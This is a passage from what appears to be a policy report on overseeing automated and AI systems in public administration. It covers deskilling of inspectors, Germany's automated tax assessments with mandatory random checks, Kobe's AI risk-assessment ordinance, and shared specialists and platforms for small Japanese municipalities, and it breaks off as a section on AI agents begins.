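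Doctors who used AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also less than before AI was introduced and supports the critics. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as many trials have shown, the later patients may have had fewer to find, or the doctors may have been under more pressure. Deskilling is still a plausible explanation for part of the drop. Researchers could test this more firmly by assigning some doctors to keep working without AI and comparing the groups after a year or more.

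There appears to be no comparable measurement from engineering or public administration. The 2026 survey recorded what departments believe about their skills, but did not test whether anyone could still find a crack or a leak. Applying the Polish result to bridge inspectors is therefore a guess, and it cannot apply in a village that has no engineer whose skills could decline.

Using risk maps to guide leak surveys might even improve the skills of the people who listen for leaks. In Fukushima City, listeners found a leak in about one of every 1,000 house-by-house checks before the city used satellite-based risk maps, and in one of every 200 afterwards. Kamogawa also had the impression that its surveyors concentrated better when they had a small area to search. Software that leads people to more real examples but leaves the judgement to them may keep them in better practice than software that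 judges for them.

### Sharing engineers

An engineer working for one average municipality will see about 55 inspected bridges a year, about three of them in grade III or IV. A team covering ten such municipalities would see around thirty bridges in those grades. The team would get more practice with serious damage, and newcomers could learn from colleagues. Regional teams can therefore address all three kinds of loss, as long as their engineers visit the bridges rather than only manage contracts.

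Local governments already commonly cooperate on procurement. In fiscal 2025, 461 municipalities had their prefecture order bridge inspections and diagnoses for them. Seven local governments in Osaka prefecture, including Hirakata, jointly commissioned a satellite leak survey. These arrangements save paperwork and let a better-qualified buyer choose the contractor, but each town still has to act on the results.

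The land ministry wants towns to go further and manage roads, bridges, pipes and parks together across municipal borders. It has chosen 11 model projects involving 40 local governments. So far only 5% of departments manage infrastructure this way, and another 4% are considering it. Those that don't most often mention money, having nobody to ask for advice, and uncertainty about who would be responsible. That uncertainty matters most when a bridge may have to close, so an agreement between towns should settle in advance whether the shared engineer can close it immediately or only advise the mayor.

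The ministry can send a team of national specialists to especially difficult cases. These teams have examined 18 structures since fiscal 2014, and repair work with national help followed in each case. This helps a village with one large, badly damaged bridge, but it cannot replace routine judgement on thousands of others. The ministry also plans to certify advisers from universities, companies and government and send them to local governments. These advisers could help a town choose an AI system and question its results, much like the shared digital specialists some prefectures provide.

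Residents can help inspect bridges. *Community-Based Sustainable Infrastructure Maintenance* (Yoshida and Tsuda, 2026) examined how reliable residents' ratings were when they inspected bridges with a simplified checklist in Tsubata, a town in Ishikawa prefecture. Such checks could reveal changes between the five-yearly inspections, if an engineer is available to follow them up.

### Recording knowledge and keeping in practice

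Toyota tried to save what its older staff knew before it was lost. The city worried that its AI would rank pipes for replacement while crews went on following their own experience. It therefore held meetings with retired and veteran staff to turn that experience into numbers:

1. They listed pipes whose failure had caused serious trouble in the past, or would do so.
2. For each pipe diameter, they estimated how many people, hours and water trucks a repair would need.
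3. They adjusted these figures for local conditions, such as travel time and what the pipe supplied.

The city now uses the results to help decide which pipes to replace first. A pipe that the AI rates as moderately likely to break can move up the list if it serves a hospital at the end of a mountain road. This is a sensible way to combine the software's estimate of how likely a pipe is to fail with the veterans' knowledge of how much harm the failure would do.

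However, the method captures only what people can put into numbers. It doesn't teach a newcomer what a leak sounds like, and the estimates go out of date when a hospital moves or the city lays a new main, so somebody has to know enough to revise them. Fukushima's waterworks expects to turn to AI for experience and unwritten knowledge as its staff become scarcer, which will be risky if nobody is left who can recognise a wrong answer.

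Staff keep their manual inspection skills by practising them regularly. Tokyo's waterworks has a training ground where staff learn to find leaks by ear. A utility could also use such a site to measure deskilling, by testing the same staff every year on leaks whose positions the trainers know. Fukuoka has kept its conventional listening surveys alongside satellite images and sensors. This costs more than relying on the new methods alone, but it keeps staff in practice and lets the city find leaks that the satellite missed.

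Small towns can't afford a training ground, and their officials have little time for courses. Nearly 7,900 local officials have taken the land ministry's inspection training since 2014, but many have since moved to other jobs or retired. More realistically, a town's officials could inspect a few bridges each year with a regional engineer and write down their own grades before they read the contractor's or the software's. At half a day per bridge, ten bridges would take each official five working days a year. A village with nobody to send would have to rely on the regional engineer's judgement.

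## German tax offices: automated decisions with random checks required by law

German law lets tax offices issue income tax assessments, the formal decisions on how much people owe, entirely by computer, provided that officials examine other returns, including some chosen at random. This is a clearer legal model of oversight without full review than any in the Japanese, South Korean or Australian cases.

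The rules took effect on 1 January 2017. Germany's 16 states run the tax offices, where officials already had little time for each return. In *Steuer 4.0*, a lecture on digital tax administration, law professor Hanno Kube (2021) says that checking an employee's return often takes less than 20 minutes.

### From the return to the assessment

Section 155(4) of *The Fiscal Code of Germany* allows fully automated assessment unless there is reason for an official to handle the case personally. The computer uses the tax return and data that employers, pension funds and health insurers send to the tax authorities. These organisations must tell taxpayers what they have reported. The law treats the reported figures as the taxpayer's own unless the taxpayer enters something different. The computer may also correct or withdraw an earlier assessment.

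A risk management system sends each tax return either to automatic processing or to an official, with notes on possible risks. The Berlin government describes it as an expert system that applies stored rules, in an answer published by the city's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia lead its programming for all the states.

Berlin counts such rule-based software as a branch of AI, but Baden-Württemberg does not. When opposition deputies there asked about the finance minister's remark that AI was handling 18% of income tax returns, the ministry replied that the risk management system had cleared those returns and that it used no AI (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung*, 2026).

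German tax returns have a field where taxpayers can enter anything they think an official should look at, and filling it in takes the return out of fully automated processing. Taxpayers can therefore ask for human judgement before the decision, whereas an Australian who disagrees with an aged-care level has to request a review afterwards.

The tax office should normally let taxpayers comment before it departs significantly from their return to their disadvantage. But it should skip this step when it replaces their figures with data that a third party had to report, according to *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026), a briefing by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the federal parliament's research service. If an employer reports the wrong wage, the taxpayer may discover the mistake only in the assessment. The assessment notice must explain how to object,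 and people can appeal against an automated assessment in the same way as one made by an official.

### Four conditions for using a risk system

Section 88(5) lets tax authorities use a risk system to decide which returns need further investigation. The system must meet at least four conditions:

1. **Random cases.** Random selection must pick a sufficient number of cases for officials to examine comprehensively. The law gives no number or percentage.
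2. **Flagged cases.** Officials must examine the cases that the system picks out. An office therefore cannot clear a backlog by ignoring the warnings.
3. **Cases chosen by officials.** Officials must be able to pull any case for comprehensive examination. They may know something that the system does not, for example that a taxpayer's restaurant has opened a second branch.
4. **Review of the system.** The authorities must regularly check whether the risk system is achieving its purpose.

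The law requires officials to examine random cases, and those they choose themselves, comprehensively. They must also examine flagged cases, but the law does not require that examination to be comprehensive. An official with 20 minutes may check only the flagged point and accept the rest of the return. The random cases may therefore be the only ordinary returns that anyone reads in full.

### Why the selection has to be random

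A risk system can flag only what its rules describe. Suppose a popular tax program starts entering the same deduction twice, and no rule covers this mistake. The returns look normal, so the system lets them through. Officials could examine every flagged return for years, and find plenty of errors, without learning about the double deduction. Toyota City had the same problem with leaks outside the zones its satellite survey had marked.

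Random selection gives every return a chance of being examined, regardless of how the rules classify it. As the first section showed, a small random sample corrects few errors directly, so it is mainly useful for revealing faults that affect many other cases. If the double deduction occurred in one return in 1,000, officials would need to examine about 3,000 random returns for a 95% chance that the sample included at least one example. At an hour per return, that would take two officials about a year. A small office could not spare that much time, but the states use common software and could pool their results.

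Random checks also discourage cheating, because someone who has worked out what the filter ignores may still be selected. They probably help prevent deskilling too, since officials who see only flagged items get little practice at judging a whole return.

All this depends on officials taking the random cases seriously. Such a case has no warning sign, so a busy official may regard it as a waste of time. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state auditors, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, records that the state tax authority had sought staff acceptance of the risk-based approach by training them to use the system and explaining that random cases serve both quality control and prevention. The need to explain this suggests that some officials had not seen the point of random cases.

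### Returns without an official

The national figures come from *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (Bundesregierung, 2025), the federal government's answer to questions from members of parliament. It gives no figures for individual states, because the federal government may not publish them without the states' consent. Berlin published its own figures in *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein* (Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen, 2025), the finance department's reply to a member of the city's parliament.

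| Share of income tax cases processed without an official | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | – | 12.9% | 14.3% | 16.7% | – |
| Baden-Württemberg | – | – | – | – | 18% |
| Berlin | 4.4% | 20.2% | 21.4% | 25.3% | – |
| Berlin, Zehlendorf office | 2.7% | 16.4% | 16.7% | 19.8% | – |
| Berlin, Marzahn-Hellersdorf office | 7.8% | 27.0% | 28.1% | 32.9% | – |

In 2024, about one in six tax returns nationally was processed without an official, compared with about one in four in Berlin. The gap between Berlin's own district offices was even wider, probably because some districts have more employees and pensioners with simple returns, while wealthy Zehlendorf has more people with income from rent, investments or businesses.

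Taxpayers filed 81% of income tax returns electronically in 2024, so paper is not the main obstacle to automation. Changes in the law add to the manual work. Berlin's finance department listed more than twenty tax laws since 2016 that had created extra checking, at least temporarily, including some that introduced new deductions and subsidies. Adapting the software to new laws also leaves programmers less time to automate other work.

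### Vacancies and coming retirements

Tax offices had the equivalent of 96,901 full-time staff in 2024, only 0.7% fewer than in 2022, but 6,869 posts, or roughly one in fifteen, were unfilled. The states' tax administrations employed 4,785 technical specialists in 2024, up from about 3,400 in 2015, so they have far more people who can maintain and test software than a small Japanese town does.

These totals don't show how many officials will soon retire. Many of the retirements are probably still to come, because Germany's largest birth cohort, born in 1964, reaches the standard pension age of 67 in 2031. Trainees will replace some of these officials. The states had 6,844 trainees for their middle and upper tax service in 2024, up from 6,507 two years earlier.

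It is harder to tell whether the remaining staff are enough. The federal government told parliament that it had no data on how many tax officials the states calculate they need. When parliament debated the automation law in 2016, the public-service union ver.di complained that the plans did not even consider staffing the offices to the level the states had calculated.

Markus Heinzten, a law professor, argues that the constitution limits how far the state can cut tax staff. Because taxation has to be lawful and uniform, the state must keep enough staff to investigate cases and must evaluate whether it has enough. On this view, a minimum of oversight capacity would be a legal duty that no budget could override. But it is difficult to show that a state has fallen below the minimum without figures on staffing needs.

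Tax offices already concentrate their auditors' time on large businesses. In 2024 they audited 29.6% of large businesses but only 0.7% of the smallest, which at that rate could expect an audit about once in 150 years. An audit of a large business brought in about €242,000 in extra tax on average, compared with €23,000 for the smallest. Choosing by size makes financial sense, but without some random audits the authorities would know little about millions of small businesses.

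### What auditors found

The Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office, has described tax assessment as a mass procedure in which fewer and fewer staff apply complex, fast-changing law to millions of people. Federal auditors had already pointed to problems with tax enforcement in 2006 and 2012. They had also recommended developing the risk system further, so they saw automation as part of the remedy for poor checking by overworked officials.

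State auditors then found problems in how tax offices used the system. The Rhineland-Palatinate report cites a 2019 Berlin audit whose title refers to a high risk of lost tax because of considerable deficits in how the city's tax offices handled the system. Bavaria's auditors had examined the risk system for the simple accounts that many small businesses and freelancers file. Better software rules would not be enough to fix the problems in Berlin, because the criticism there concerned the officials' part of the work.

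Staff shortages can also weaken the regular review of the system. In September 2025 Berlin listed nine pieces of tax software that were ready for use but that it had not introduced, citing a lack of staff and more urgent work for all nine. One analyses the share of returns that the risk system lets through without involving an official. Berlin had postponed this tool while the automated share rose by four percentage points in a year. The city can still count automated returns, as its figures for each office show, and it may review the system in other ways.

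### Kassel's tax proposals and an AI pilot elsewhere

Kassel, a city in the state of Hesse, is testing a different way to save work. Its tax office prepares the assessment for the taxpayer. Particle.news' *Hesse Sends About 4,700 Prefilled Tax Proposals in Kassel Pilot* describes how it worked in 2025:

1. The office picked people who were required to file a 2024 return and would otherwise have received a reminder.
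2. It calculated their tax from data that employers and insurers had already reported.
3. It sent each person a proposal, which they could accept, correct or replace with a full return.
4. If the person did not object, it issued the formal assessment after four weeks.

In the pilot, the tax office prepares the return instead of the taxpayer, but it selects returns for examination as before. The taxpayer is the first to review the return, and the office treats silence as agreement. Taxpayers will probably notice if the proposal wrongly lists a second job. The office knows their wages but not, for example, what they spent on tools for work, so the proposal can omit deductions, which taxpayers are less likely to notice. The tax-help association VLH supports the project in principle but warns that it could disadvantage taxpayers (Pappelbaum, 2025, *Steuererklärung ohne eigenes Zutun*). People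 who owe more than the proposal states have little reason to correct it, so the office still needs its own checks.

Hesse's finance minister reported positive first reactions to the project. By June 2026 the state had sent out more than 200,000 proposals, according to ntv's *Mehr als 200.000 Steuer-Vorschläge an Bürger verschickt* (2026). That is about 7% of the 2.8 million returns of all kinds that Hesse completed in 2024. The scheme is for people without a tax adviser whose only income is from employment or a pension. Hamburg, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, Schleswig-Holstein and Thuringia are now taking part as well, according to Moschinski's *Ämter übernehmen die Steuererklärung* (2026). About 45,000 people in Schleswig-Holstein have left their return to the tax office, and the scheme could eventually serve about a million taxpayers nationwide.

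These figures measure how many people accept the proposals, but not whether the proposals are correct. Hesse could find out how often people accept a wrong proposal by fully examining a random sample of the accepted ones and asking those taxpayers about their expenses.

Kassel's tax office also houses TECLION, Hesse's centre for AI in tax administration, which has developed AI applications since 2019. Hesse had expanded the centre to 40 staff by May 2025 and wanted to use AI to help investigate "cum-cum" deals, share trades made to avoid dividend tax. But the first German pilot of AI in ordinary tax assessment is in North Rhine-Westphalia, where four tax offices began using an AI module alongside the existing risk system in May 2025, according to PwC Deutschland's *Nordrhein-Westfalen setzt als erstes Bundesland auf Künstliche Intelligenz in der Steuerveranlagung* (2025). The state hoped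 to process returns faster and more accurately.

Randomly selected returns would matter more if such a module learned from past examinations. Officials examine flagged returns much more often than others, so a model trained on their findings would learn mostly about the kinds of error the old rules looked for. Fully examined random returns would add examples of errors those rules missed.

### Secret rules

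The law forbids the authorities from publishing details of the risk system if this could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a chapter in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the technical details are secret. Taxpayers cannot find out why the system sent their return to an official, and researchers cannot test whether it flags some groups more often than others without good reason. The public also cannot judge whether the number of random cases is "sufficient".

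The administration replies that disclosure would help people evade tax. This is convincing for the rules themselves. If, hypothetically, the system ignored donations below a certain amount, publishing the threshold would invite people to claim slightly less. Australia's health department had a weaker reason to withhold its aged-care equations, because an applicant cannot easily fake a three-hour assessment.

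The argument for secrecy is much weaker for results than for rules. An evader would learn almost nothing useful from the number of random cases a state examined last year, or from the share in which officials changed the tax, but these figures would let parliament and the public judge the system. Berlin and Baden-Württemberg have published the share of cases they decide automatically, so states can hardly need to keep that figure secret. Giving auditors confidential access to the rules is a reasonable compromise, provided they have the staff and technical knowledge to test them.

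The Deutscher Finanzgerichtstag, a forum of tax judges and practitioners, also objected to the law on principle. It told parliament in 2016 that equal taxation requires the authorities to check the facts, and it wanted the draft of section 88 revised. The draft let tax offices consider cost when deciding how much to investigate, as the law does today. Two people with the same income can therefore receive different scrutiny because one return was cheaper to check. But full review by officials who had less than 20 minutes per return did not guarantee equal treatment either, and random checks at least make it possible to measure how much the office misses.

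### Why tax is an easier case

Kube points out that tax law deals largely in numbers and suits algorithms. Its rules are detailed, and employers or insurers can confirm many of the facts. An official who re-examines a random return can usually work out the correct tax. The right answer is harder to establish for a Japanese care committee, because two competent panels may disagree about how much help a person with dementia needs.

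Tax mistakes are also easier to undo than mistakes in child protection. A taxpayer can object and get money back. An office that can't examine a case in time may issue an assessment that stays open to later review, as it usually does for businesses. Underpayments cost the state money but rarely put anyone in danger. A random check that finds a wrongly closed child protection case six months later may come too late for the child, and families seldom report a danger that the office has overlooked.

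The 2016 reform added parallel provisions on full automation to Germany's general administrative law and its social law, which covers many benefits. The social-law provision doesn't require random checks. A benefits office could adopt them anyway, since reviewing only the people who receive help would miss applicants who were wrongly rejected. It would need to check a larger share of cases than a tax office does, act on the results within weeks, and keep an official involved in every decision that depends on judging a person's situation.

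Japanese municipalities, where officials are debating whether someone must check every case, may find the workforce behind Germany's random checks the hardest part to copy. German officials still handle most returns themselves, so they know what a correct one looks like. If the automated share rose to 80% or 90%, new recruits would see few ordinary returns except those selected at random, and tax offices would have to select enough of these to train staff as well as test the software.

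## Rules and shared specialists: Kobe's AI ordinance and support for small towns

Japanese municipalities largely decide for themselves how to oversee AI, whereas Germany's tax offices follow a national law on automated decisions. Kobe, a port city of about 1.5 million people west of Osaka, has made oversight a legal duty through an AI ordinance that took full effect on 27 September 2024. The ordinance requires officials to assess the risks of important AI uses in advance. Kobe has about 10,500 officials in general administration and public enterprises, and a department for digital strategy. A town with one digital official could easily copy the ordinance but would need people from elsewhere to apply it.

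### What Kobe's ordinance requires

Kobe's first rule, in May 2023, banned staff from entering confidential information into generative AI that the city had not confirmed as safe. In a March 2025 presentation to the internal affairs ministry's working group, the city said no other Japanese local government had put such a rule into an ordinance. Kobe then wanted rules for other kinds of AI too. It cited the spread of AI in child protection and nursery admissions, and the Dutch benefits scandal, which it said had pushed about 26,000 households into hardship.

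Under the guideline that accompanies the ordinance, officials must carry out a full risk assessment if they want to use AI for:

- formal decisions about residents and businesses, such as taxes and benefits
- drawing up or reviewing the city's basic plans, including identifying problems and setting goals
- anything else that could seriously affect people, such as payments under the city's own rules, or official advice that bears on somebody's life, health or property

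The head of the section that wants the system fills in a worksheet of 48 items. Kobe's Digital Strategy Department reviews it and gives a score under each of ten headings, which include privacy, fairness, security, staff training and responsibility for decisions. The assessment form defines the scores as follows:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The section has not properly identified the risks or worked out how to deal with them |
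| 2 | It has worked out how to deal with the risks |
| 3 | It also has the organisation to do so consistently |
| 4 | It is doing so consistently (only for systems already running) |

A single score of 1 means rejection. The section has to explain how it will guard against automation bias, what records the system keeps and where people can complain. An official must always make the final decision. The section has to plan tests to show that the service will not get worse, for instance by running the old method alongside the new one for a time. If these plans are inadequate, the Digital Strategy Department can ask the section to postpone or cancel the project.

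After a year the section compares the system with the original assessment and reports any changes. After five years the department reviews everything again. A major change in what the system does or what data it learned from requires an earlier review of the parts affected. Five years is a long time for generative AI, so much depends on whether the section notices when its vendor replaces the model.

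Less risky uses need only a short checklist, which the section completes and submits to the department. If the AI's output will reach residents or staff automatically, the section has to consult the department first. The worked example on the form is a system that analyses residents' enquiries to improve the city's website. The suggested test of success is that at least half the staff asked find the system useful. That is reasonable for a website but would be a poor test for a benefit decision, because staff can find a system useful without noticing its mistakes.

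The ordinance keeps the ban on entering confidential information into generative AI without clearance. Unusually, the guideline also bars officials from using generative AI to write documents setting out the city's position for the assembly. This use is common elsewhere. The ministry's working group heard of one local government that had used AI-written text in about half of its mayor's answers.

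Contractors whose work falls into one of the three groups above need the city's consent before using AI that relies on machine learning, except to turn images or speech into text. They also need consent before giving confidential information to generative AI. According to the bill that Kobe's mayor submitted in February 2024, these duties apply to contracts signed from April 2025, so older contracts are exempt until renewal. A contractor could use a rule-based program, like the one that matches children to nurseries in Saitama, without asking for consent under this rule. Kobe considered imposing duties on AI developers and requiring certification by an independent body, as the European Union does, but decided that one city could not do this alone.

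The bill allowed the city to start using an AI before assessing it if the public interest was too urgent to wait, but the city was supposed to try to assess it soon afterwards. It contained no penalties, and it required the city to publish its guideline but not its assessments.

### What is known about the results

Kobe does not appear to have published how many assessments it has made, or any case in which it changed or refused a proposed use. Without this information, residents cannot tell whether the department stops weak proposals or sections have learned to write answers that score 2. A public list of assessed systems, with their scores and the changes the department asked for, would take little extra work because the forms already exist. The city's 2026 trial of AI in public assistance would be a good first entry.

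The city publishes which generative AI tools it has cleared. Kobe City's list from September 2024 contains four tools, none of them cleared for confidential information. Kobe City's updated list (2026) shows nine clearances for confidential information by June 2026. They cover software that transcribes and summarises conversations, and automated telephone services that answer questions about water supply and city taxes. One of the nine is a renewal for the water-supply service, granted in December 2025, eleven months after the first clearance, after the service had gained another AI model. So Kobe follows up at least some changes by vendors. But these clearances concern information security, so they don't establish whether the telephone services give correct answers.

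The risk assessment has a similar limit, since its scores mainly reflect what a section plans to do. A section that promises a final decision by an official can pass without showing how many errors that official would catch. Kobe could get this evidence by planting some known mistakes during the trial period, when the old and new methods run side by side.

The department that scores the proposals also promotes AI within the city. It has held demonstrations, an ideas workshop and training to get more staff to use the tools. This gives it useful knowledge, but also a reason to approve projects. Kobe's mayor can appoint part-time advisers with expertise in AI or law and ask for their opinion on an assessment. Requiring their opinion for formal decisions about residents would make the review more independent.

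Many of the people responsible knew little about AI when the ordinance took effect. Section heads received training on the assessments in October 2024, a month after the duty began. In January 2025 the city trained 46 heads of bureaus and departments, about 90% of whom had never used generative AI. Of about 1,800 staff who answered a survey in September 2024, about 30% had used the city's main AI tool, and a quarter of those users had tried it just once.

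### Governments without a guideline

Most local governments that have written rules for generative AI use internal guidelines, which do not need the assembly's approval. Their number has grown quickly, as the internal affairs ministry's annual survey shows:

| Date | Guideline in place | Drafting one | No guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 359 | 232 | 1,197 |
| End of 2024 | 647 | 137 | 1,004 |
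| 31 October 2025 | 853 | 198 | 737 |

All 1,004 local governments without a guideline at the end of 2024 were municipalities other than designated cities. Ten months later, 737 had no guideline, or 41% of all local governments. Roughly 850 governments had adopted generative AI by then. Almost exactly as many had a guideline, but these were not necessarily the same governments.

The ministry issued its template in December 2025, after the latest count, so the count cannot show whether the template helped. The ministry adapted it from one the Digital Agency wrote for national ministries. Besides the training, checking and reporting duties described in the first section, the ministry's template forbids staff to enter information from work into AI tools they have installed on their own devices. Staff must know which tasks and kinds of information their employer allows. They must also correct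 discriminatory wording and make sure the text does not infringe copyright or put anyone at risk. The template includes a form for reporting incidents, and serious ones go to the official in overall charge of AI.

A guideline can be useful even where nobody has time to enforce it, because some rules take almost no effort to follow. An official who knows the rule can keep case notes out of a private chatbot without help. A contract or setting that stops the vendor from training its model on the town's data protects every user at once. A written rule also gives a junior official grounds to object when a manager wants to skip a step.

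Rules that require staff to check AI output take up their time whenever they use the tool. Suppose, with invented figures, that a town's staff produce 40 AI drafts a day and need ten minutes to check each one properly. Checking would take almost seven hours, close to one official's working day. If the town sets aside no time for it, staff will either skim the drafts or stop using the tool, and the guideline may make skimming look like a proper check.

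One respondent to a public consultation on AI made the same objection in a comment published by Osaka City, warning that having staff check every AI output by eye could become a formality and overload them. The respondent suggested that a second AI look for factual errors and personal information, and that people handle its alerts. This might save reading time, but somebody would have to test the second AI too, and staff would never see the errors it missed.

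Training does not fully solve the problem either. In *Report of Group A*, Mastumoto describes an interview with an unnamed Japanese local government that has an AI ordinance and risk assessments. Some staff there used AI often and others never had, and attendance at digital training was voluntary. Mastumoto doubted that the organisation could rely on all of them to question the AI's output. This is one interview, but Kobe's survey found similarly uneven use.

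A small town that copied Kobe's worksheet would also have difficulty providing the independent review, because the official who understands the system well enough to complete the worksheet is often the only one who could check it. Filling in the form would be easier. At an assumed and modest 15 minutes per item, the 48 items would take 12 hours, which most towns could manage for the few important systems they buy.

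### Sharing specialists between towns

The ministry wants local governments to name someone in charge of AI, supported by an expert assistant. Many already have similar posts for digital work. In April 2024, 1,083 municipalities had a chief information officer, usually the mayor or a deputy, and 569 had an assistant to that officer, often from outside the government. But the working group noted that these assistants do not necessarily know much about AI. It expected towns outside the big cities to struggle to find assistants who do, and suggested that several towns appoint one jointly or that prefectures send them one.

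Some prefectures already share digital specialists. Hiroshima and its municipalities hire them jointly, and 18 of the 19 work in municipalities. Ehime and its municipalities share a group of experts, and Nagano's specialists work through a joint association. Gunma uses secondment, in which one government temporarily lends staff to another.

The table estimates how much time such specialists could give each municipality. Only Hiroshima's number of specialists is real, and the other rows assume five each. All rows assume that specialists spend a tenth of an 1,800-hour working year on AI and divide that time equally among municipalities.

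| Prefecture | Municipalities | Specialists | Municipalities per specialist | Hours on AI per municipality per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | 23 | 18 | 1.3 | 141 |
| Ehime | 20 | 5 (assumed) | 4 | 45 |
| Gunma | 35 | 5 (assumed) | 7 | 26 |
| Nagano | 77 | 5 (assumed) | 15 | 12 |

With 141 hours a year, a specialist could review a town's contracts, test a new system and look through a sample of its outputs. Twelve hours would be enough to fill in one worksheet like Kobe's, or perhaps to review several that the town had filled in itself. The specialist could not check ordinary outputs every day in either case, so that work stays with the officials who use the system.

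Hiroshima's ratio would be hard to reach everywhere. Nagano would need about 60 specialists to match it, and Japan as a whole about 1,360. Municipalities would have to compete for them with vendors, which are also short of engineers.

The form of sharing also affects what a specialist can learn. Someone who works in a town hall several days a week hears about the workaround staff use when the software rejects a foreign resident's name, while an adviser who joins a monthly online meeting learns only what officials think to mention. But an adviser to fifteen towns will notice if a vendor gives each of them a different explanation for the same fault. Secondment can build skills on both sides, but the town may lose the knowledge when the loan ends unless one of its own officials has worked alongside the specialist.

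Hyogo, the prefecture that includes Kobe, offers lighter support. According to its January 2026 slides, the prefecture assigns each municipality a liaison official who takes questions on any digital subject. It also planned to design support for each municipality after studying its situation. A liaison can help an official who has no technical colleagues by telling them whom to ask, but cannot replace someone able to test a system.

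Schools can sometimes help too. Ube, a city in Yamaguchi prefecture, worked with a local technical college to analyse service-counter data using generative AI. Students could also run test questions through a town's chatbot, as long as they do not see residents' records.

### Shared platforms

If several towns use the same AI service, a specialist's work on it benefits all of them. Tokyo's generative AI platform, A1, has 53 municipal users. As with standard record systems, one team can test the platform for everyone and repeat the test whenever the model changes. In a hypothetical case where each test takes 50 hours and the model changes four times a year, testing would take 200 hours a year, or less than four hours per municipal user.

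Tokyo has also sorted possible uses of AI into three colours. Blue uses carry relatively little risk and officials should adopt them actively, yellow uses need careful attention to risk, and red uses should wait until technology and law have developed further. A small town could use such a classification instead of writing its own, and spend its limited time on the yellow uses.

The Digital Agency provides ministries with the national government's own generative AI service, Gennai. A trial for local governments was due to run from about October 2026 to September 2027. It only lets municipal officials use AI to search some of the data behind Gennai, which should help them answer questions they would otherwise send to a ministry. The agency plans to report the results in autumn 2027. The government will then decide whether to offer the service more widely, depending on whether it works, how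 much it saves in total and who would pay.

In Aichi prefecture, 39 municipalities already share a chatbot that answers questions about moving house, pregnancy and childbirth, according to papers for the ministry's July 2026 study group. The prefecture wrote a basic set of questions and answers, and each municipality adapts them to its own services. The prefecture can correct a mistake in the common text once for all 39, but only a municipality's own staff know about local changes, such as a clinic moving.

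### Which checks to do once and which to do locally

| Task | Once for everyone | In each municipality |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Find out where the data goes and whether the vendor trains on it | Control who has access and what they enter |
| Accuracy | Test the model on common tasks, and again after every update | Test it with local documents and rules |
| Unusual cases | Collect known weaknesses and warn users | Decide cases that do not fit the system |
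| Complaints | Look for patterns across municipalities | Reopen the case and explain the result |
| Stopping | Withdraw a faulty version | Carry on without it |

Security is the easiest of these to check centrally, and the national government already does some of this checking. It keeps a register of cloud services that meet its security standards, and municipalities may use those services for some kinds of sensitive information. In February 2025 the office of the national privacy regulator pointed out that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, stores its users' data in China, where Chinese law applies. A village can hardly be expected to investigate this for every AI service on the market, and the answer would be the same for every municipality.

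Local data are much harder to check from outside. Kobe has a system that answers staff questions by searching 497 internal documents from 13 sections, and it receives between 1,000 and 1,700 visits a day. When an official asks how many days of wedding leave temporary staff get, for example, the system shows the answer with the passage it came from. A central test can show whether the model's answers match such passages, but not whether the source document is out of date, so somebody in the section responsible has to keep it current. A town's staff likewise have to keep information about its own subsidies and fee reductions current.

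Unusual cases and complaints also need someone with local authority. A resident who receives a wrong answer about a benefit wants the benefit office to correct it, and the operator of a national platform has no power to do so. Local officials should still report the error to the operator, because the same error may have occurred in other towns.

### How much to centralise

Small governments have asked for AI to be provided centrally. Members of the ministry's working group repeatedly said it was inefficient for hundreds of municipalities to buy AI separately, and small municipalities found it hard to show that the benefits justified the cost. The group concluded that the national government should offer a safe AI service to municipalities that want it. A June 2025 cabinet plan similarly describes preparing data and quality rules as a heavy burden for small municipalities.

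In June 2026 the mayor of Ichinomiya, a city in Aichi, expressed a personal worry that municipalities would each develop AI separately and later have to standardise it, as happened with their earlier systems. The mayor hoped the worry was unfounded, but noted that the Financial Services Agency was reportedly working with banks on a customer-service AI for regional lenders, and wondered whether the internal affairs ministry could do the same for municipalities. The comparison with earlier systems supports acting early, but it is also a warning about standardisation, because the move to standard record systems ran late and raised running costs.

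Local autonomy is the main objection in principle. The working group itself wanted national support to respect differing local circumstances, and thought municipalities should help shape the service while the government builds it and keep giving their views afterwards. According to press reports that the Ichinomiya mayor mentioned, ministries use Gennai to draft answers for the national parliament, while Kobe forbids its officials to use generative AI for the equivalent documents for their own assembly. Both choices are defensible for an elected government, so a shared platform should let each municipality switch off functions and set stricter rules than the national ones.

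Sharing one AI service also creates the danger, as with the certificate software, that it fails for every municipality at once. As an invented example, suppose that 53 municipalities each chose their own service, and that each had a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, about one municipality a year would be affected, and its neighbours could help. If all 53 used a better-tested platform with a 0.5% chance of failure, the average would fall to about a quarter of a municipality a year, but any failure would affect all 53 at once. Separate services might also share the same underlying model, which would make their failures less independent.

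The shared platform is clearly the better choice for drafting letters or searching manuals, because officials can work without it for a few days. Before relying on one for benefits or child protection, towns would need to have practised doing the work by hand. A central operator could reduce the danger by releasing each new version to a few municipalities first and waiting to see whether they complain before releasing it to the rest.

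The July 2026 study group listed as open questions what kind of shared platform would suit small municipalities, whether they should only buy systems together or also operate them together, and who is responsible for what an AI system has done. In the certificate cases, the privacy regulator held municipalities responsible for errors in their vendors' software. A town would find it even harder to supervise a platform run by the national government, which also supplies much of the town's money. Any agreement to join should therefore give the town the test results for each version, the records of its own cases, a deadline for responses to the faults it reports, and the right to stop using the system without permission.

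## AI agents in Japanese municipalities: the 2026 debate on how much officials must check

Most of the AI that Japanese municipalities use produces something for an official to read, such as a draft letter or a list of likely leaks. An AI agent can also act on its output by updating a record, sending a notice or approving a payment, so a mistake can take effect before anyone sees it. In July 2026 the internal affairs ministry convened a study group to discuss which tasks agents could take over and how much of their work officials would still have to check.

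### The study group and its timetable

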